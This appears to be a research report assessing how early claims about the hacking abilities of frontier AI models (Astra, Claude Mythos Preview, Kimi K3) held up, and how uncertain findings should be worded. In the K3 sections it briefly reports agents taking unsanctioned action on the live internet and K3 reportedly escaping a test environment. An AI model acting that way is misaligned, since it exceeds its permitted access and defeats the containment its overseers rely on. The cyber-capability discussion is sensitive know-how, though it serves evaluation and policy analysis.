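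The lag also explains why the NCSC could act on AISI's test of Astra without safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards protect British companies from people who misuse Astra through OpenAI's service, but not from attackers who download and modify a similar model from another developer. The test without safeguards is therefore more relevant to planning a year ahead.

### Private proof and early warning

The main criticism of OpenAI's first statement is that nobody outside the company could check it. Arkolith's *OpenAI Pauses Astra Work After Cyber Risk Test* argued that the pause itself mattered less than whether independent testers could reproduce the risk assessment.

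By that standard, OpenAI's judgement has done fairly well. Irregular confirmed a sharp rise in ability and found zero-days in other products, and AISI reached the same rating using its own test. But neither published a repeat of the browser and operating-system trials, which were OpenAI's best evidence in September. AISI's support also came 116 days after the first warning and almost three months after Astra's release, too late to help the public judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

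Unpublished evidence is a particular problem when the warning it supports also works as advertising. If OpenAI had later decided that Astra was not Critical, outsiders could not have told whether the warning had been a reasonable precaution or an exaggeration.

There is still a good case for the early warning. If OpenAI had waited until it was confident, the public would have learned about Astra's abilities on 1 September, two days before the release. The August warning gave governments, testers and companies almost four weeks to prepare. They couldn't patch flaws that OpenAI hadn't named, but they could get ready to test the model and to install security updates faster once it came out.

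The announcement may also have made it easier for other developers to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' earlier report. A developer that fears losing ground to rivals has more reason to slow down if it can see one of them doing so, which requires the pause to be public.

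OpenAI could have warned just as early and still published more. It could have named the standard benchmarks, given any scores on them and said who employed the experts, without revealing unpatched flaws. For instance, if OpenAI already had Astra's ExploitBench score on 7 August, publishing it would not have helped attackers, because every flaw in that test was already public.

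## Did the first reports on Claude Mythos Preview hold up?

Anthropic was much less tentative about Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI would later be about Astra. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them "without any human steering". Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before similar models spread.

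### What outsiders could check in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then reviewed the reports to filter out trivial bugs. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

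Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Outsiders could check very little of the first reports. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the reported flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Specialists could examine the few published examples and confirm that they were real, but they couldn't tell whether there were thousands of flaws, whether the examples were typical, or whether the model had worked alone.

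Carlini and colleagues admitted that some claims were hard to verify, so they published hashes of their unreleased reports. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed since April. Until then, readers can't use the hash to judge how serious the flaw is.

The technical post also contained limits that were easy to miss. Anthropic's staff had worked with the model on one browser attack, which let a web page write directly to the core of the operating system. On Linux, the model could turn an ordinary account into full control of a machine, but several thousand scans produced no working attack from outside. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all their exploits beat fully hardened systems, but in their main public example the model attacked a part of the FreeBSD operating system where the usual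 defences happened not to apply. That break-in was serious, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do against well-protected targets.

### One AISI report, opposite readings

AISI published its first evaluation later in April. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. It completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. It never completed Cooling Tower. These tests used puzzles and simulated networks, so they could not confirm or refute Anthropic's claim about thousands of zero-days in real software.

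AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Readers tended to rely on one of AISI's two statements. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, relied on the first and called AISI's analysis "broadly consistent" with Anthropic's claims, though more measured about hardened systems. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, relied on the second and opened with "The jury is still out". Both readings are defensible, because AISI had confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it threatened companies with good security.

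Two other accounts went further than AISI had. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested any hardened networks, so it could not have found this. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, wrote that AISI expected the model to struggle against strong defences, and he modestly lowered his estimate of the danger. AISI had not said this. A better reason to lower the estimate is that the model failed seven times in ten on a network with no defenders, though it was still making progress when its token budget ran out.

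The newer checkpoint completed both ranges a month later, which strengthened AISI's claim about what the model could do. The ranges still had no active defenders, so the result didn't show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### The sceptics' case

Some of the early doubts were about missing information. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. The technical post describes the set-up and mentions where staff helped, which addresses part of the complaint, but a developer's description is weaker evidence than a full record of the runs.

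The security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called the examples a "highlight reel" in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* and asked how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. The false-alarm rate matters a lot because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. A model that flags all 10 but also flags a fifth of the sound functions will produce 2,008 reports, of which only about one in 200 is right.

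Anthropic answered five weeks later, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Outside research firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real. Schneier and Lie had asked about unfiltered output, which probably contains more false reports. But the filtered figure is more useful to a security team, because people only have to read the reports that pass the filter.

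Another argument was that smaller models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported tests by AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. The testers gave eight small or cheap models the vulnerable piece of FreeBSD code, and all eight spotted the flaw. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

Fort's team had already done much of the search by isolating the right code. When the team later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly classified the flaw as fixed every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that these models could find and exploit the flaws by themselves. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, because that system can narrow the search and remove false alarms.

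*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test closer to Anthropic's. The security company Semgrep gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. This result is good evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, but it doesn't prove that only Mythos Preview could have succeeded. Anthropic needed about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, so a handful of failures by another model would be weak evidence that it couldn't find the flaw.

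AISLE later did better. Fort wrote in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan, so Mythos Preview had evidently missed some flaws that other AI systems could find.

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many benchmarks. The forum essay replies that those benchmarks mostly tested general hacking or known flaws, whereas Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding and exploiting new ones. It concedes that GPT-5.5 is much cheaper and may be the better choice for most security work. Wiblin argues, and it seems right, that if two companies had models this capable, the ability was spreading faster than people thought, which was more reason to worry.

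The best-known practical test was a scan of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access to the model had scanned the code for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which was low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

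Defenders of Mythos Preview replied that there was little left to find. Curl is unusually well tested, and earlier AI tools had already led to two or three hundred bug fixes. But a few weeks later, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project. Only one came from the first Mythos scan, as far as his posts show. The scan had clearly missed flaws, though none that Stenberg considered terrible. The defenders' explanation is therefore a poor one, although one scan by one person doesn't show how well the model would do with more effort.

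### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence on 11 June. The index that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) mostly measured exploit-writing. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The exact size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but even three months is a real jump.

The index relied partly on Anthropic's own work. Much of the improvement came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym and helped to develop the smart-contract test. However, the designers of ExploitBench verified Anthropic's results and AISI ran its own tests, so favourable testing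 is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

To judge the model's skill at finding flaws, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities reported by 21 large software organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later found that June's count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement.

These counts don't show how much is due to a better model and how much to a larger search. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort.

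Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, and the forum essay credits 271 of them to Mythos Preview. That leaves 152 from other sources. Wiblin estimates that Mozilla fixed roughly 65 a month in February and March. The model probably made a large difference, but the number of fixes unrelated to it also more than doubled.

A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget on the same code. The test in Anthropic's April post came fairly close, though it fixed the number of runs rather than the amount each model spent. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused the mildest kind of crash in 150 to 175 cases and the next mildest in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of these two kinds, two to four times as many, depending on whether the older model's categories overlap. It also took complete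 control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. This suggests a solid improvement in finding flaws and a much larger one in exploiting them.

Epoch AI thought the model's main advantage in finding flaws might be fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. Because the model is good at writing exploits, it can test whether a suspected flaw is real before a person reads the report. The security company Cloudflare considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. The curl scan is also broadly consistent with this. Besides the five supposed vulnerabilities, it reported about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false alarms. Three mistakes in about 25 reports is 12%, close to the 9% in Anthropic's May figures. The scan did worst at distinguishing ordinary bugs from security problems.

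### Which claims survived

Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up best. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while only one other model did this at all, with two flaws. On ExploitGym, it succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. One of its ExploitBench attacks used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, a designer of the benchmark, had discussed with another specialist and dismissed as too complex. These tests also support the claim that the model can write exploits without human help.

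The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was probably right about the number but too generous about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers, nearly five months after the launch. Agreement looked worse than it had in the two earlier checks:

| When | Who checked the ratings | Result |
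|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's contractors | Agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports |
| May | Mostly outside research firms | Confirmed 62.4% of 1,752 high or critical ratings |
| About five months after launch | Software maintainers | Rated 51.3% of findings high or critical, compared with 91.5% for Claude |

The three checks measured different things, but the first two are hard to reconcile. Of the 1,587 flaws that proved real in May, the reviewers confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, so exact agreement on those flaws can't have been above 69%. The 198 reports in April were probably not typical, and Epoch AI's praise for the model's judgement of severity now looks too generous.

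Even so, thousands of serious flaws would remain. By 22 May the model had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. If 90.6% were real and maintainers downgraded them at the rate Garrity found, roughly 3,100 would keep that rating. This estimate is rough, because the flaws with published ratings may not be typical either. Anthropic's partners separately reported more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, but they had received free access to the model and mostly graded their own findings.

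Repairs have been slow. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier suspected something "fishy" about the data because of this. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws of all severities, or 12%. The total includes flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which fits Stenberg's account of an overwhelmed curl team.

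The slow repairs don't show that the findings were false, but the "true positive" rate also calls for caution, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Garrity found 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in the public ledger. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, about one in six.

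The claim about every major operating system and browser is still partly unsettled. Public records confirm flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and Firefox. They also list a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, that seems to match one Anthropic described in April without naming the product. But the ledger covers only open-source software, so it can't confirm what Anthropic found in closed systems such as Windows. It also can't show that the model found nearly all the flaws without steering, because a published flaw looks the same however much help the model had.

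Some of the most alarming statements came from other people. In an explainer video published a few days after the announcement, Wiblin described "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, writing that Anthropic had not released enough information to confirm that the model could break into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. He added that it might find serious flaws in all of them but be unable to link enough of those flaws together to get in.

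## What did the early assessment of Kimi K3 leave open?

Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview while outsiders argued about what it could do. They had much less time to argue about Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Until the weights were published, outsiders could use K3 but could not run their own copies. AISI and CAISI published their joint preliminary assessment on 23 July, a week after the launch. CAISI had taken about three weeks to produce its 21-page report on GLM-5.2, which had until then been the best open-weight model at hacking.

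The deadline mattered because Moonshot could not take the weights back once they were public. It could train K3 to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse that training. A warning after 27 July could still help defenders, but it would come too late to persuade Moonshot to wait. TechInformed reported that Moonshot did release the weights, under a licence that allows anyone to modify and redistribute them.

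### What the two institutes found

AISI and CAISI reported results from ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run the model's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (32 steps) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
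| Full solves of The Last Ones | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3's 32% probably reflects good progress on the early stages of an exploit and little on the later ones. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per flaw. If all 16 apply to every flaw, K3 averaged about five flags, which is what a model gets for reaching and triggering a flaw, before it controls any memory. The leading models averaged about twelve, enough to escape the engine's own sandbox.

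On the simulated network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. CAISI and AISI concluded from the one success that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success is enough to support the claim that K3 can do this, but its underlying success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 45%.

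K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards switched on. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The table doesn't show this because it compares what the models can do, not how much help users can get from them.

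### The stated limits and the August update

CAISI and AISI said their results were preliminary and came from a small set of benchmarks. They had run only selected cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but did not explain those specifics. Perhaps they did not want to send private hacking tasks to servers they didn't control. AISI had said it would run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public, which fits this explanation. But the institutes did run The Last Ones, AISI's own test, so this concern can't fully explain the limited testing.

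K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores. Even that interval probably doesn't account for the possibility that K3 is much better or much worse at attacking networks than at writing browser exploits.

CAISI updated the assessment on 12 August without saying what it had changed. The main figures evidently stayed the same. Shen (2026) reported scores of 32.2%, 24.4% and 76.2% on 24 July in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and these match the updated version where its text gives figures. The caveats about hosting and the single benchmark weren't new either, since TechInformed had repeated them by early August.

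The one sign of a possible edit is a discrepancy over The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that only a small group of models could solve it, but in CAISI's updated text, solves are "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". CAISI may have changed the sentence, or The Decoder may have misread it.

The update didn't add the missing tests. AISI had stopped its related cyber evaluations on 28 July, one day after the weights were due, because agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet. That may be why, in late October, AISI's blog still listed no fuller evaluation of K3. At that point, the preliminary assessment was still the institutes' main public finding on the model.

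### How politicians and journalists used it

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited American innovators. This was accurate, but he left out that the finding was preliminary, that K3 had completed a simulated network attack, and that anyone would soon be able to download the model.

Lutnick had been less restrained about an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In NIST's announcement, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". MeriTalk put that quotation next to CAISI's reminder that the results were preliminary.

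Six days before the K3 assessment, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, had used the model to make nearly the opposite point to Lutnick's, warning that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was arguing for light regulation and cited K3's first place in a ranking of models that write code for websites. Sacks and Lutnick could both be right about the results they cited, since a model can be excellent at building web pages but mediocre at breaking into browsers.

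Journalists also interpreted the assessment in different ways. Shen presented it as a challenge to Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese models. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, stressed that the weights would be public in four days and reported that K3 had "no safeguards against offensive use". CAISI and AISI had claimed only that K3's safeguards didn't prevent hacking attempts in their tests. TechInformed led with the one full solve but explained that this did not show how reliably K3 could attack real corporate networks.

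In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, quoted the assessment's finding about safeguards and asked how the department would manage the risk from Chinese open-weight models (Khanna, 2026). He also cited a report that K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August. Khanna didn't mention that K3 had performed "significantly below" the leading models, so he used the assessment about as selectively as Lutnick did.

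### Two true statements, different policies

K3 was well behind the leading models, but it could attack a weakly defended network. Its gap with those models matters most to anyone asking whether the United States is keeping its lead. The gap also suggests that K3 gave well-funded governments little that they couldn't get from a better model.

The second statement matters more to a small company with old servers and no security staff. It is no safer just because an American model would have broken in more reliably. It needs to patch its systems and make a first break-in harder, regardless of which models are more capable.

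GLM-5.2 is probably the most useful comparison for deciding whether to publish K3's weights, because attackers could already download that model. K3 got six steps further on average and completed the attack once. The institutes listed four models that had completed it before, all of them closed. Publishing K3 therefore seems to have given anyone with enough computing power an ability previously available only through companies that could monitor its use.

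The cost of trying is unlikely to deter many attackers. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt on one of its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If K3 costs no more than Opus, ten attempts would cost at most about $850. However, each attempt on a real network would risk detection by its owners, whereas nobody monitors AISI's range.

### Did the tests undersell K3?

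One objection is that the institutes' set-up suited K3 badly. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, described the model as slow and apparently "hungry for tokens", and critics suspected that it had reached the 100-million-token limit while still making progress. AISI's earlier work makes the objection more plausible. In its July comparison of open and closed models, which did not include K3, AISI wrote that its method "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it had made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

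The token limit could have held back the stronger models too, since some of them were still improving when their attempts on The Last Ones ended. The limit would have affected the ranking only if it held K3 back much more than it did them. A chart of K3's progress against tokens used would help settle this. If K3 had levelled off well before the limit, as GLM-5.2 did at step 11, a bigger budget would probably have made little difference.

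On ExploitBench, "slightly" may be an understatement. Kang and colleagues had more than doubled another open-weight model's score, from 32.4%, with software that kept it from giving up. They tested it on only 21 of the 41 flaws, so the figures aren't comparable with K3's, but the increase shows that a model scoring in the low thirties can be capable of scoring much higher. Better software might also have raised the leading models' scores, although they had less room to improve.

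There are also reasons to think the gap was real. Mowshowitz thought that K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use. If the same applied to hacking, its scores would overstate its ability. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about attacks. This is a reasonable guess, but The Decoder goes too far in treating the test results as support for it, because K3 would also have scored below the leaders if Moonshot had copied nothing and was some months behind.

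The objection therefore casts doubt on how far K3 is behind, but probably not on whether it is behind. To catch up, K3 would need to gain 44 percentage points on ExploitBench and more than 11 steps on The Last Ones.

### Irregular's test of a self-hosted copy

Irregular later removed one of the main restrictions by running K3 on machines it controlled. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers three benchmark suites that AISI and CAISI had not used.

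On the narrow Atomic tasks, K3 forged certificates, exploited browsers and corrupted memory, among other things. It was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. It adapted public exploit techniques to constrained environments, built its own tools and checked each stage before starting the next.

K3 also became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, the private set of simulated attacks with monitoring tools that react to the intruder. GLM-5.2 had often finished exploring a system or completed an early stage of the attack, but had never solved a scenario. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026.

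K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real systems with no planted flaws. Irregular saw "meaningful progress" in the attempts, but K3 never turned it into a working attack. Similarly, on ExploitBench, K3 earned credit for early stages but never ran its own code. When Irregular later compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, Sol solved 34 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, though the suite may have changed since K3 was tested.

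Irregular confirmed the July ranking of K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the strongest closed models, using different tests and without the hosting restrictions. It thought K3 was limited more by unreliability over long attacks than by gaps in basic security knowledge, which is consistent with K3 completing The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

The Last Ones has no active defences, so K3's one success there in the July assessment could have depended on their absence. K3's solve on CyScenarioBench makes that explanation less convincing. But Irregular didn't publish K3's success rates, the number of attempts or the token budgets, so its report can't show how often K3 succeeds at such attacks or whether a bigger budget would have helped.

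### How many months behind?

AISI also measures the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the closed model that performs most like a given open one and comparing their release dates. In July it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 (released in February) on narrow hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 (released the previous November) on the cyber ranges.

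The estimate describes the best open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. CAISI put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but that figure covers overall ability, not only hacking.

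AISI and CAISI didn't say how many months K3 was behind the frontier, but AISI's earlier results allow a rough estimate. K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview, announced in April. K3's score was closest to Opus 4.6's, which puts it about five months behind, within AISI's estimated range. The gap in scores looked much wider because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had advanced the frontier so far in the spring. AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict how quickly open models would make the same jump.

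AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

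Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even after that reduction, K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download, was about as good at attacking AISI's new networks as one of the strongest American models of the summer.

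## How should an early finding be worded?

On its blog, AISI sums up the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in one sentence, saying the model "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". That is true, but it leaves out K3's complete attack on a simulated company network (see "What did the early assessment of Kimi K3 leave open?"). Many people read only a summary like this one, so its wording matters. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have decades of practice putting uncertain findings into short statements, and AI testers can borrow some of their methods.

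### Words with fixed probabilities

British intelligence analysts express likelihood using a "probability yardstick" of seven fixed terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. A UK government news story traces it to Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s, and *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current version. Analysts use words because most of their evidence isn't quantitative, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The yardstick also discourages phrases like "Y might happen", which sound like a judgement without committing the analyst to one.

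US agencies have a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets their standards for analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own.

| UK yardstick | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
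| Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The three scales define some common words differently. British and American analysts would call a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". A tester who borrows these words should therefore print the probability range next to them.

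None of the scales includes "we cannot rule it out" or "may". OpenAI used both about Astra in August 2026, apparently to mean the same thing (see "What was said about Astra, and what did later tests find?"). A reader could reasonably have taken either phrase to mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

A developer that can't offer a probability can state a planning assumption instead. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level. It also reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Readers could see what the company was going to do and part of the reason, without OpenAI claiming to know what its next model could do.

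### Likelihood and confidence

Two estimates can give the same probability but deserve different levels of confidence, because one rests on more evidence. Suppose one model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a task and another succeeds in 60 of 100. A tester would put either model's chance of success on the next attempt at about 60%, which is "likely" on the UK yardstick, but should be more confident in the second estimate. If each model then fails five times in a row, the first model's success rate falls to 40% (6 in 15), which is only a "realistic possibility", while the second's falls to 57% (60 in 105), which is still "likely".

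British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from how likely they think it is to be true. The rating depends on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They add a statement explaining the sources of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For a preliminary finding, this statement may be the most useful part, because it in effect lists the tests that still need doing.

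The IPCC also rates confidence separately from likelihood, on five levels from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule makes sense because many readers would take "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

Following that rule, a developer could write: "There is a realistic possibility (40% to 50%) that the model meets our threshold. Our confidence is low, because we have tested it on only two products over four days." Readers would then know roughly how worried the developer was and how easily the estimate could change.

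The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also ask analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. This would help in cyber assessments too. A tester who has watched a model break into one browser and assumes it could break into others should label that claim as an assumption.

### The yardstick in Britain's cyber assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment team uses the yardstick for every judgement it makes. Its latest assessment of AI and hacking, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. The agency also gave judgements for that period in its annual review of 3 November 2026 and in public remarks by its chief executive:

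| Judgement | Term | Range on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |

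The first three come from The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) and the last from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

Readers can't always tell whether the agency is using a term formally. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, says AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". On the yardstick, this would mean a 25% to 35% chance that AI fundamentally changes those goals, which seems far too high. The writer probably meant "unlikely" in its everyday sense.

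Several headlines omitted the probability from the ransomware judgement. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) kept "highly likely" in the story but replaced it with "must expect" in the headline. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) used "will" in its headline and "will likely" in its summary. The agency's press office also omitted the probability, describing the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" in the full headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

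These headlines also widened the claim from ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware to AI attacks of any kind. If the predicted ransomware attack doesn't happen by 2028, many people will think the agency was wrong, even though it had allowed a 10% to 20% chance that the attack wouldn't happen by then.

A single forecast is hard to grade. In May 2025, for example, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rated the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 as "unlikely", or 25% to 35%. Nineteen months later, AISI reported that two Astra models had taken over its Zero Energy network without human help. That isn't strong evidence that the forecast was bad, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and Zero Energy was a simulation in which the attacker started inside the network.

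The next sentence of the 2025 assessment has held up less well. It states that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", with no probability term, although it makes nearly the same claim as the sentence before it. The assessment also gives no confidence rating for the judgement. Its warning that "technical surprise is likely" partly makes up for these omissions.

### What readers take from uncertain wording

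Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered in 1951 how differently people understand words for probability. His office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", by which Kent meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

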